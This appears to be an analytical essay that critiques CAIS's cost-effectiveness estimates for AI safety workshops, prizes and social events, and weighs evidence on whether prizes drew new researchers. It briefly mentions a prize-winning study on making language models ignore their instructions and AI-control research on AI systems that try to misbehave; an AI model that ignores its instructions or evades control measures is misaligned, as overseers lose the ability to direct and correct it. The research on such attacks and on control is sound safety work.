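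**Type of researcher.** CAIS gave a research scientist a weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. An hour of a professor's research therefore counts as much as 100 hours of a student's. Students' weight rises to about 0.67 after they graduate, an average over the jobs they might get. Much of that average could come from the few who become professors, since even a 5% chance of a professorship adds 0.5.

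These weights roughly doubled the workshop's figure, because CAIS believed a high proportion of participants were professors. If the rest had been PhD students, about one professor in every six participants would have been enough to double it. The same weights cut the Trojan challenge's figure by more than half, because many of its entrants were engineers.

A reply to readers' questions about the model gives two reasons for the gap in weight between students and scientists: few students get a scientist's job, and the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD. The weight for professors is harder to defend on those grounds. A professor may influence a whole research group, but may also be the person least likely to change direction after a one-day event.

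**Research topic.** CAIS assumed that everyone had average ability, so the sevenfold increase at this stage comes from topics. The invented programme raised the average relevance of participants' research by 0.01. CAIS assumed that the real programmes raised it by 0.05 to 0.1 over the long term, which is equivalent to one in every 100 to 200 participants moving permanently from a topic with a relevance of 0 to one with a relevance of 10.

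CAIS worked through the Trojan challenge as an example. It gave research on Trojans a relevance of 10. It thought that half the entrants' research (leaving out engineers) would have been on Trojans anyway, and that the other half had a relevance of 0.1. The average before the challenge was therefore

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

CAIS expected a figure of 5.15 afterwards. It describes this as 2% of research shifting to Trojans, but if 2% of all research had shifted, the figure would have been 5.25. The lower figure fits a shift of 2% of the half that was not already on Trojans. CAIS assumed that engineers did not change topic.

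The last stage of the estimate divides the workshop's figure by about 14. It adjusts for changes in productivity and for people leaving AI, but nearly all of the reduction comes from treating research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed. At that rate, sixty years of steady work are worth about 4.5 years of work done today, which alone divides the figure by more than 13.

CAIS discounts later research because new areas of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher can influence many who come later. It suggests that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, had started a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. CAIS thought even a 30% discount rate was plausible, which would cut the workshop's total from 360 QARYs to around 225. Someone who thinks the best safety research must wait for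 more advanced AI systems would choose a lower rate, or even value later work more than work today.

### The social event, the Trojan challenge and direct funding

The table gives CAIS's final estimates for its three programmes, two hypothetical ones and two examples of funding a researcher directly.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
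| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| ML Safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event does best because it cost only about $15 per person, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the Trojan challenge. CAIS also assumed that attending it changed people's research almost as much as the workshop did. That assumption is hard to believe for everyone counted, since CAIS tried to include anybody who stayed for more than five minutes.

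Even if the estimate is right, a funder could not have spent the workshop's $110,000 on socials as cost-effectively, because only a limited number of people at one conference will come to a party about machine learning safety. CAIS acknowledged that socials "scale much less well than workshops and prizes", and did not conclude that it should drop the other programmes.

The Trojan challenge did badly because many of its entrants were engineers, whom CAIS gave a low weight and did not expect to change topic. Half of the other entrants' research was supposedly on Trojans already. The contest's one advantage over the workshop was that every entrant had to work on Trojans for a while, but in the model this work did little to make up for the small effect on later careers.

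CAIS's estimates depend heavily on a prize's topic. It imagined a contest on power aversion, a topic with a relevance of 100, that was like the Trojan challenge but with $15,000 less in awards. CAIS estimated that this contest would produce nearly nineteen times as many QARYs as the Trojan challenge. The more relevant topic accounts for a factor of ten. The rest of the difference may arise because few entrants would already be working on power aversion, so the 2% shift would apply to nearly all of their research.

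The comparison with direct funding is less straightforward than the table suggests, because CAIS's assumptions favor direct funding. CAIS assumed that the funded scientist had ten times the average ability and moved from a topic with a relevance of 0 to one with a relevance of 10. Under these assumptions, a year of the scientist's work is worth 100 QARYs before discounting and 84 after. One reader of the code could find only ability values of 1 and asked where the 10 came from.

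CAIS also assumed that the benefit of funding the scientist ended with the funding, whereas workshop participants kept their slightly different research interests for the rest of their careers. If the scientist also stayed on the new topic and someone else paid their later salaries, the same method would give about 420 QARYs, or a little over 800 per $1 million. The workshop would then be about four times as cost-effective as funding the scientist, instead of twenty times. A scientist who spent a year working full time on a new topic is, if anything, more likely to stay with it than someone who watched a talk.

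CAIS also estimated the value of programmes for students. Per $1 million, it estimated 340 QARYs for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a well-funded university group and 19 for a summer course. The time discount greatly lowers these estimates, because a research year eight years from now, when an undergraduate might finish a PhD, counts for about a sixth of one today. CAIS therefore ranks programmes for professionals above those for students partly because it believes research is urgent.

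### What the last $75,000 in prizes bought

The workshop's estimated 3,300 QARYs per $1 million is an average for the whole event, including people who watched the talks but didn't compete for prizes. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the prizes should have been as large as they were.

CAIS's hypothetical cheaper workshop is more useful for this. It is the same workshop with $75,000 less in awards, which leaves $25,000 for prizes and a total budget of $35,000. It produces 250 QARYs, about 70% of the original benefit for about a third of the cost. The value of the extra prize money follows by subtraction, using CAIS's rounded figures:

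(360 − 250) ÷ 0.075 = about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million.

The first $35,000 works out to about 7,000 per $1 million (250 ÷ 0.035), so the last $75,000 bought roughly a fifth as much per dollar. CAIS did not publish this calculation. Both totals are rounded to the nearest ten, so the figure for the last $75,000 could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 1,600 per $1 million.

That is still nearly nine times the estimate for funding a scientist directly, so someone who trusted the model and had no better options could defend spending the full $100,000. The ratio falls below two if the scientist stays on the new topic after the grant. By CAIS's own figures, the cheaper workshop and the power aversion prize together would have been a better option. They would have produced 740 QARYs for $85,000, which is about twice as many as the real workshop produced and $25,000 less than it cost.

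CAIS did not estimate the benefit of a workshop with no prizes, so its two figures don't show how much of the benefit came from holding the event, but they can be used to calculate an upper limit. The model assumes diminishing returns to prize money, so the first $25,000 must add at least as much per dollar as the rest, which means at least about 37 QARYs. A workshop without prizes could therefore have produced at most about 210 QARYs. It would have cost only about $10,000, so it might have done nearly as well per dollar as the social event, or much worse if most of the benefit came from people who entered for the money.

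The marginal estimate is also less reliable than the average. CAIS had seen a workshop with $100,000 in prizes, but it had to guess how many people would enter for $25,000. It set the curve relating money to participants "very informally", using survey answers for the actual budget and intuition for other budgets. It recommended "healthy skepticism" about the results.

McAllister and Gal, who doubt that prizes attract submissions, would presumably expect prize money to have much less effect on the number of participants. If the same people would have entered for $25,000, the workshop would still have produced all 360 QARYs, and the other $75,000 would have achieved nothing. On the other hand, a $100,000 prize pool could make people take the subject more seriously, including people who never enter. The model leaves this out because CAIS assumed that a larger prize pool changed only the number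 of participants, not how much each of them changed research direction.

### Where the estimates came from

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* describes most of its inputs as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". CAIS staff then adjusted the numbers to make them consistent and to reflect their disagreements with outside practitioners. They had also redefined some of the quantities after asking the practitioners about them.

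The most important guess is how much participants changed their research topics. CAIS asked people with direct experience of the programmes what they thought participants worked on, and what participants would have worked on otherwise. It then multiplied these answers by its own relevance scores. CAIS calls this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and recommends that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

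The relevance scores are also opinions. CAIS noted that two plausible views about relevance could produce results differing by more than a factor of 1,000. A 1% chance of moving someone to a topic scored 1,000 counts the same as a certainty of moving them to one scored 10. Someone who agreed with Gebru about this kind of research might score most of CAIS's preferred topics near zero, and the workshop's estimated benefit would nearly disappear.

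CAIS also assumed that authors' work while preparing their workshop entries was hardly more relevant than what they would have done anyway. By CAIS's own estimate, then, the prizes led to very little extra safety research in the winning papers, and almost all of the 360 QARYs come from what people did afterwards. This fits the suspicion that many entrants submitted papers they had already planned to write.

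The x-risk awards were meant to help with later research, and only they were designed to change how researchers thought. But CAIS combined their effect with the ordinary effects of taking part in a workshop, so its model cannot be used to compare the benefits of the $50,000 for x-risk analyses and the $50,000 for best papers.

In the model, an average scientist who moved permanently from a topic with a relevance of 0 to one with a relevance of 10 would be worth about 42 QARYs after the discount. The workshop's 360 QARYs are equivalent to between eight and nine such scientists. A professor who made the same move would be worth about 420 QARYs, more than the whole workshop. The last $75,000 in prizes would need to have moved two or three scientists, or to have had about a one-in-four chance of moving one professor.

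Put this way, the estimate does not seem outlandish for an event with several hundred participants. To match direct funding at 170 QARYs per $1 million, the workshop would need to produce only about 19 QARYs, equivalent to a less than even chance of changing one scientist's direction for good. But the model can establish little, because the result depends on whether one professor changed direction, and asking practitioners for their impressions of the whole group is a poor way to find out.

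CAIS tested some of its less contentious assumptions, including labour costs, the seniority of participants, the number of researchers per entry and the hours they spent on it, by varying them by factors of roughly 1.3 to 3. The results for the workshop and the Trojan challenge were "somewhat stable", although CAIS was using a logarithmic scale, which makes a doubling look small. The estimate for the social event was less stable. Half of the event's small budget went on fixed costs, so higher labour costs could leave no money for attendees.

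None of these tests allowed for a programme doing harm. The model doesn't include the possibility that $50,000 in prizes for discussing existential risk puts researchers off the whole subject, and it leaves out safety work outside research, such as lobbying or drafting laws. CAIS acknowledged that it might have missed other important effects, including the way programmes interact. For example, the workshop might matter mainly because someone later applied for a grant, in which case it would be hard to say how much credit each programme deserved.

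### What readers doubted and how CAIS replied

One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* found that the code for the social event assumed a rise of about 25% in the average relevance of attendees' research, from 0.206 to 0.2574, and commented that this was a surprising effect for a single social. The code gave about 0.5 QARYs per attendee, 0.6 per workshop participant and 0.1 per entrant in the Trojan challenge. The workshop figure means that each participant, including people who only watched one presentation, produced the equivalent of seven extra months of full-time adversarial robustness research.

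The reader traced most of the social's effect to one line of code, which adds 0.2 × 3 to 0.2 × 100, and guessed that it represented 103 people who each gained 0.2 QARYs. CAIS's description of its method suggests that the line may instead represent a fifth of a person moving to a topic with a relevance of 3 and another fifth to a topic with a relevance of 100. If so, about 97% of the social's estimated benefit would come from a one-in-five chance that a single attendee took up one of the topics CAIS valued most.

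The same reader noticed that the code divided the total by 400 attendees, although the model's expected attendance was about 312. If the total was right, dividing by 400 would understate the social's effectiveness by about a fifth. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the effect itself. CAIS does not seem to have replied to these points.

Another reader asked how CAIS had estimated the number of "conversions", meaning people who changed topic because of the workshop or the social. CAIS said it had relied on practitioners' beliefs and agreed that the process was far from perfect. It wanted to survey participants before and after future events, and accepted that better methods might contradict its current numbers.

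CAIS also argued that conversions did not matter much for comparing its programmes. Its assumed effects on research topics differed by a factor of only about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and average seniority weight by about seven. The reader objected that the ranking would change if workshops actually converted 100 times as many people as socials, or the reverse, and still had no idea why the practitioners believed what they did.

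The reader's argument is stronger. Counting conversions leaves CAIS's ranking unchanged only because CAIS guessed that every programme had a similar effect. A researcher who spends weeks on a paper and an appendix about existential risk could easily be ten times as likely to change direction as someone who drops in on a social. That difference alone would make the workshop and the social about equally cost-effective, if most of the workshop's benefit came from authors. Conversions matter even more in the comparison with direct funding, because a grant can require a scientist to work on a particular topic, while a workshop can at most persuade them.

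A later commenter asked which inputs came from evidence such as feedback surveys and which were CAIS's own views, and whether the results had changed CAIS's spending. There seems to be no public answer. One would be useful because CAIS offered $250,000 in the SafeBench competition after publishing a model in which smaller prizes did more good per dollar.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect since

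CAIS does not appear to have published the comparison of research records it recommended, and no independent follow-up of the 2022 participants seems to be public. Enough time has passed to attempt a follow-up, because later research is discounted so heavily in the model that about 57% of the workshop's estimated benefit should have occurred by October 2026, less than four years after the event.

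CAIS's assumptions imply that about 0.7% of participants permanently changed topic, an effect that would be hard to detect by comparing averages. Suppose that 10% of similar researchers took up safety work over the same period without attending. In a comparison of 570 participants with 570 similar researchers who did not attend, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, more than twice the implied effect. Such a study could rule out a very large effect, but it could not distinguish CAIS's estimate from zero.

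Interviews might be more informative, because the model gives so much weight to a few senior people. If a professor started a safety research programme after the workshop and could explain convincingly why it would not have happened otherwise, that one case could account for the whole estimate.

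## Whether the prizes reached new researchers or paid existing ones

CAIS's estimate rests on a guess that a few people changed direction because of its workshop. A sceptic would guess that almost nobody did, and that most of the prize money went to researchers who would have submitted the same papers without a prize.

### The sceptical position

The timing of the ML Safety workshop is good evidence for the sceptical view. The workshop was announced nine weeks before its deadline, which left little time for new experiments, so most entries were probably under way before anyone offered money for them.

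Some of the papers must have been close to finished. ICLR's deadline for full papers was 28 September 2022, two days before the workshop's. At least four of the workshop's accepted papers appeared at the next ICLR: *Interpretability in the Wild*, *Semantic Uncertainty*, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* and *Canary in a Coalmine*. These papers needed full-length drafts by 28 September whatever the workshop was offering, and entering them for a share of $100,000 then took very little extra work.

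Other authors took the same paper to several workshops. OATML (2022), a machine learning group at Oxford, lists a paper on causal confusion, in which an agent learns from misleading correlations in its training data, at three NeurIPS workshops that year: ML Safety, one on offline reinforcement learning and one on causal machine learning. Its authors included Rowan McAllister and Yarin Gal, who doubt in their guide for organisers that prizes attract submissions. Their own paper fits that view, since they also took it to workshops where the safety prizes were not on offer.

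The sceptic can add that judges tend to pick experienced authors. This needn't involve favouritism, because established groups usually have better code, more computing power and more practice at writing papers. Those advantages can still matter when submissions are anonymous, as the AROW workshop required.

The ML Safety workshop drew people who were already involved. Hendrycks and colleagues list 133 accepted papers, at least eight of which have an organiser or invited speaker as an author. David Krueger, who gave one of the talks, co-wrote five of the accepted papers. Ezgi Korkmaz was the sole author of five others, mostly on the robustness of reinforcement learning. A sceptic would say that the prizes were a bonus for an existing research community, and that the largest sums went to the people who least needed encouragement.

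Research isn't always as slow as this argument assumes. Perez and Ribeiro, who won one of the two known best-paper awards at NeurIPS, studied how to make a language model ignore its instructions. Riley Goodside, a programmer, drew wide attention on Twitter to such attacks around 12 September 2022, 18 days before the workshop's deadline. Perez and Ribeiro could plausibly have started then and finished well within the nine weeks, because their experiments needed only handwritten prompts and access to GPT-3. But the sudden public interest in the subject explains their timing at least as well as the prize does.

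### Three meanings of "new"

Whether the money reached new researchers also depends on what "new" means. An author may be new to the topic if, for example, they have never published on adversarial attacks. They may be new to the safety community, the loose network of people who see their work as reducing serious risks from AI and who read, fund and employ one another. Or they may be new to research altogether, like a student with a first paper.

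A researcher can be new to the AI safety community but not to their technical field, or the reverse. The ML Safety programme includes a paper by Jiaxin Zhang on detecting anomalies in accelerator physics data, and one by five authors on attacks against systems that set energy prices. These authors may have had no previous contact with the safety community, but they presumably knew the technical areas they were working in. By contrast, a student who joins a safety lab and writes a first paper there is new to research but entered the community before any prize.

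Funders had reasons to care about different kinds of new researcher. CAIS wanted machine learning researchers in general to know the arguments about risks from AI, so it had most reason to care about reaching people new to the AI safety community. The AROW prizes were meant to draw robustness researchers to a neglected kind of attack, so a better test for them is whether they reached people new to that topic. Neither funder said it was trying to increase the total number of researchers.

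Most papers at the ML Safety workshop appear to be on familiar topics. About 30 of the 133 titles contain some form of the word "adversarial", and five contain some form of "align". Only one abstract, for Paul de Font-Reaulx's paper on AI systems whose aims change over time, mentions existential risk. The x-risk analyses would have been in appendices, so the abstracts don't show how many authors wrote one. They do suggest that the $50,000 for such analyses changed the papers themselves very little.

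### The cost of an extra paper

The sceptic's complaint is about additionality, and it can be turned into a price:

cost per extra paper = prize money ÷ (papers submitted − papers that would have come anyway).

Suppose a workshop offers $100,000 in prizes and receives 100 submissions, 90 of which would have come anyway. The prizes bring in ten extra papers, at a cost of $10,000 each. Dividing the prize money by all 100 submissions gives an average of $1,000, which is only a tenth of the cost per extra paper.

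The price depends heavily on a number that nobody observes, as the table shows for the same invented workshop.

| Papers that would have come anyway | Extra papers | Cost per extra paper |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | $2,000 |
| 80 | 20 | $5,000 |
| 90 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 95 | 5 | $20,000 |
| 99 | 1 | $100,000 |

If a workshop with prizes receives 100 papers, a supporter who thinks 80 would have come anyway and a sceptic who thinks 99 would have come disagree by a factor of 20 about the cost of each additional paper. An organiser couldn't settle the argument by comparing two editions, because submissions could easily vary by 19 papers from one year to the next.

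At the real workshop, the $100,000 in prizes comes to about $750 for each of the 133 accepted papers. If a tenth of those papers were submitted because of the prizes, each of the 13 or so extra papers cost about $7,500. A full calculation would also include rejected submissions, but their number isn't public.

Whether $10,000 is a good price for an extra paper depends on the paper. In CAIS's model, a PhD student costs $250,000 over five years, so $10,000 pays for about ten weeks of a student's time, which might well be enough to produce a workshop paper. A prize that caused such a paper to be written would therefore cost about as much as paying someone to write it.

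Often the prize money would only have moved a paper from one workshop to another. If nine of the ten extra papers in the example already existed and would otherwise have gone to a different workshop, the $100,000 produced one new paper. A funder might still value the other nine because their authors met a safety audience, but it should then count them as introductions and compare their cost with that of introductions made at a party or a talk.

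The half of the prize money that went to x-risk analyses does better on this measure, because few authors would have written them for free. A sceptic would have to argue instead that the organisers got the analyses they wanted, but that these may not have been worth much.

The formula also shows that a prize can attract papers from one group and pay another. Suppose newcomers wrote all ten extra papers in the example and none of them won. All the money would have gone to authors who would have entered anyway, but the prize would still have attracted ten papers from newcomers. The prize may therefore have worked even if the sceptic is right about who received the money.

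### The known winners before and after

Four best-paper winners from 2022 are public, two from the ML Safety workshop and two from AROW. The second AROW winner was Yaniv Nemcovsky, a PhD student at Israel's Technion, for a paper on deceiving systems that navigate by camera. According to Technion (2022), he wrote it with the engineer Matan Jacoby, under the supervision of Chaim Baskin and Alexander Bronstein. The attack uses a physical patch placed in the scene, a type of threat named in AROW's prize condition.

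| Lead author | Award | Earlier papers on safety or robustness | Later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Griffin | ML Safety | None known | At least three |
| Fábio Perez | ML Safety | None known | Unclear |
| Jenny Schmalfuss | AROW | At least one | At least two |
| Yaniv Nemcovsky | AROW | At least one | At least one |

Griffin's winning paper appears to have been his first on AI safety, but he wrote it with people who knew the field well. Joar Skalse had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), one of the best-known papers on how a trained system might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Five other papers on the workshop's programme also had Skalse, Alessandro Abate or both as co-authors. The University of Oxford describes all four authors as members of the same research group.

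Griffin stayed in safety research. In 2024 he was lead author on *Games for AI Control*, written with Abate and Buck Shlegeris of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, among others. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave. He later worked on AI control at the UK's AI Security Institute. A funder would be pleased with this career, but a student in that group could easily have had it without a prize.

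Perez is the most likely to have been new to the topic. His earlier papers were about classifying images of skin lesions, and he worked at AE Studio, a software company that later built up its own alignment research. The winning paper's abstract describes its attack tool as a "prosaic alignment framework". "Prosaic alignment" is safety community jargon for aligning systems built with current methods, so he and Ribeiro had either been reading about alignment already or picked up the language for the workshop. If they read about alignment because of the workshop, that was a small success for its organisers. It is unclear whether either published more safety research.

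The AROW winners were already working on attacks. The University of Stuttgart announced Schmalfuss's award alongside her main-programme paper at ECCV. That paper was due in early March 2022, shortly after the Future Fund launched, so the fund's prizes can't have started her interest in attacks. She followed the snow paper with one on other kinds of adversarial weather in 2023 and a benchmark for robust motion estimation in 2025. Nemcovsky had co-written a 2019 preprint on defending image classifiers against attacks, and published another paper on adversarial patches in 2024. His winning paper also appeared at the Asian Conference on Computer Vision in December 2022, so he had another outlet for it.

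Whether the prizes reached new researchers depends on what "new" means. Two of the four lead authors, Griffin and Perez, seem to have been new to the topic. Up to three were new to the safety community. Schmalfuss and Nemcovsky were computer vision researchers with no obvious ties to it, and Perez may have had few. At most one, Griffin, was new to research, though he was already in a safety-minded group.

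At least three of the four kept publishing on safety or robustness. But the two AROW winners continued their existing work, and neither seems to have moved towards the safety community's main concerns. None of the four clearly changed direction because of a prize.

The Future Fund's regranting programme also sponsored a third workshop, at ECCV 2022, with prizes for recognising objects in images unlike a model's training data. *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Image Classification Track* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning method for one track. Most of the team worked at the research institute of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras.

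The Hikvision team's method adapts a model to unfamiliar test images by treating the labels it learns from as unreliable. Several team members had published a closely related technique in 2021, so they were not new to the topic. They do seem new to the safety community, but their case shows why funders can't aim only to reach outsiders. Better image recognition in unfamiliar conditions is useful to a surveillance company, and a philanthropy worried about AI might not have chosen to reward such a company for that work. It is unclear how much the prize was worth or whether the team received it.

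### Why winners are a poor guide

Winners differ from the other entrants because judges selected them for the quality of their work. Suppose that 20% of entries come from newcomers, and that an experienced author is four times as likely to win as a newcomer. The share of awards that go to newcomers is then

0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4) = about 6%.

With four awards, there would be about a 78% chance that no newcomer won anything, so four experienced winners are quite compatible with a workshop where one in five entries came from somebody new. Counting newcomers among the winners could also overstate the effect of the prizes, because an award could go to a newcomer who had been planning to enter for months and would have come without a prize.

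Winners' later work is no better as evidence that the prizes had an effect. People who write good papers on a subject often write more of them, and their supervisors, grants and unfinished projects keep them working on it. Crediting the prize would require knowing what Griffin or Schmalfuss would have done if they had lost. The effect on losers also matters, since they outnumber winners. Losing might discourage a newcomer who had hoped for $10,000, or it might make no difference to someone who enjoyed the workshop.

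The four known winners are also an incomplete sample, since neither workshop seems to have published a full list. Universities often announce awards, so academics are overrepresented among the known cases.

### Evidence from other sciences

*Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) studied prizes on a much larger scale, across more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. It compared the growth of topics whose researchers had won a prize with that of similar topics without one. Over the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and 33% more citations, kept 55% more of their scientists and attracted 37% more new entrants. Extra research funding did not account for the growth.

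This is the most encouraging result for supporters, particularly because growth was stronger when a prize carried money, belonged to a single discipline and rewarded recent work. The workshop awards had all three features. But Jin, Ma and Uzzi studied recognised scientific prizes that people across a discipline hear about, while few people outside a workshop learn who won its best-paper award.

The matching may also leave some differences between the groups. Prize committees try to pick important subjects, and experts could recognise a topic that is about to grow quickly before its publication record shows it. Some of the growth would then have happened without the prize. The same problem would affect safety prizes in 2022, because interest in language models was about to rise sharply.

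However, even a very weak version of the effect could justify the spending. If a topic would gain 1,000 new researchers over the period without a prize, a 37% increase would add 370. A workshop award with one hundredth of that effect would add about four, at roughly $27,000 each for $100,000 in prizes. Four extra people among a thousand would be hard to detect, which is partly why the data haven't settled the argument about these prizes.

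In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change research direction even slightly. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, sometimes invites applications on a subject it has chosen. Myers studied how scientists' responses to these invitations depended on how close the subject was to their existing work.

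This supports the sceptic. NIH research grants often pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, while a workshop prize offers a small chance of a much smaller sum. If it is hard to get scientists to change what they study with grants, a prize is unlikely to lead anyone to start a new research programme.

The comparison is not exact, because changing subject requires more of medical researchers than of many machine learning researchers. A biologist may need new equipment, new staff and years of training, whereas Perez and Ribeiro needed access to a language model. Entering the x-risk awards required even less. Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, enough to make up for the extra cost. A prize might similarly be worth paying if it attracted even a few unusually good entrants.

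*The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (De Leon and McQuillin, 2020) measured how presenting a paper at a conference affects its citations. It used the 2012 annual meeting of the American Political Science Association, which was cancelled at the last minute because of Hurricane Isaac, after the programme had been set. The study compared the change in citations for papers on the cancelled programme with the change for papers at a similar conference, using 29,142 papers in all. Presenting at the meeting raised a paper's chance of receiving any citation within four years by about five percentage points.

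*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the same cancellation to study collaboration. It followed 17,467 academics and found that the cancellation made people about 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant. This design is stronger than those of the prize studies because the hurricane that caused the cancellation had nothing to do with how promising the papers were.

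These results are more relevant to travel grants than to prizes. The $100,000 from 2022 would have paid for about 43 trips like Evžen Wybitul's. If each traveller presented one paper and the citation effect applied in full, about two more papers would have received a citation (43 × 0.05 = 2.15). That seems like a poor return, although it leaves out new collaborations and whatever travellers learn. The return would be even lower if some travellers, like Wybitul, would have gone anyway.

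The effect may also differ between a political science meeting and a machine learning workshop. Machine learning researchers usually post their papers online before a conference, so presenting may add less to a paper's visibility. A workshop is small enough for a newcomer to meet most of the people working on a subject, so attending may lead to more collaboration. Neither benefit can have been large for the 2022 prizewinners, because the ML Safety workshop and AROW both took place online.

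### How to test the effect of a prize

The simplest useful study would be the one CAIS recommended, a before-and-after comparison with a control group. The controls could be authors at another NeurIPS workshop that year, matched by subject, seniority and past output. If S is the share of a group's papers that deal with safety, the estimated effect is

(S for entrants after − S for entrants before) − (S for others after − S for others before).

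If the entrants' share rose from 20% to 35% and the others' share rose from 10% to 20%, the estimated effect would be 15 minus 10, or five percentage points. Subtracting the others' increase corrects for interest in safety that was rising anyway. This matters a great deal for 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, nine days before the ML Safety workshop, and many researchers turned to language models and their safety in the following months.

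The study would need the names of rejected entrants as well as accepted ones, since leaving them out would bring back the problem with winners. The organisers should have that list. The study would still have a weakness, because people who choose to enter a safety workshop may already be moving towards safety research. Comparing entrants who just won an award with those who just missed one would deal with this better, but it would measure the effect of winning the prize rather than of offering it, and one workshop gives too few awards for the comparison.

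AROW allows a different comparison because it ran for several years. The chip company NVIDIA provided a best-paper award in 2020, and the AI security company RealAI paid for awards in 2021. The Future Fund's $30,000 came in 2022, and the workshop ran again in 2023. Somebody could classify every paper in the series by whether it met the fund's condition, then check whether the share that met it rose in 2022 and stayed up afterwards.

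The series seems to have attracted the kind of work the condition described even without the prize. The NVIDIA award in 2020 went to a paper on semantic robustness, which concerns changes such as the angle of an object, well beyond the tiny pixel changes usually allowed. CVF's *Adversarial Robustness in the Real World* (2021), a list from the Computer Vision Foundation, includes a paper on optical Trojans, and CVF's *Workshop on Adversarial Robustness in the Real World* (2023) includes one on attacking systems that recognise activities in images and explain their answers. A full count of such papers could show whether 2022 stood out, but it would only be suggestive, because the Future Fund sponsored a single edition and the workshop moved between two conferences with different authors.

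Random assignment would give a much clearer answer. A funder could find 40 similar workshops across NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and toss a coin to decide which 20 could advertise a $5,000 prize. The prizes would cost $100,000, the same as the ML Safety workshop's. If workshops receive 50 submissions on average, with a standard deviation of 15, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of

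15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = about 4.7 papers.

Such a trial could reliably detect an increase of about 13 papers per workshop, or 27%. Adjusting for each workshop's submissions in the previous year would reduce that to about eight papers if those counts had a correlation of 0.8 with the current ones. The trial would probably still miss an increase of two or three, so it could show that a $5,000 prize was useless only if supporters were claiming a fairly large effect.

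The trial would also have to account for papers that move between workshops. If prizes drew five papers to each funded workshop and took five from each unfunded one, the difference between the two groups would be ten papers per workshop even though nobody had written anything new. Organisers could reduce this problem by choosing workshops that don't compete for the same authors, and by asking entrants where else they had submitted or planned to submit the paper.

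A cheaper version would leave the prize open to everyone but vary who hears about it. The funder could email 2,000 researchers who had never published on safety and mention the prize to a random half. Any difference in submissions between the halves would come from the mention of money, and the funder could follow both groups' publications for years. But if only 1% of those not told about the prize submitted, that would be about ten people, and submissions from the other half would have to be much higher to give a clear result.

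Organisers can collect some evidence without a trial. They could ask on the submission form when the authors started the project, whether they had published on the topic before, and whether they would have entered without the prize. Some authors would give the answer they thought the funder wanted, especially if they expected the judges to see it, so the judges should not see the replies until they have chosen the winners. The start date would be the hardest to misreport, because code repositories and earlier drafts are usually dated.
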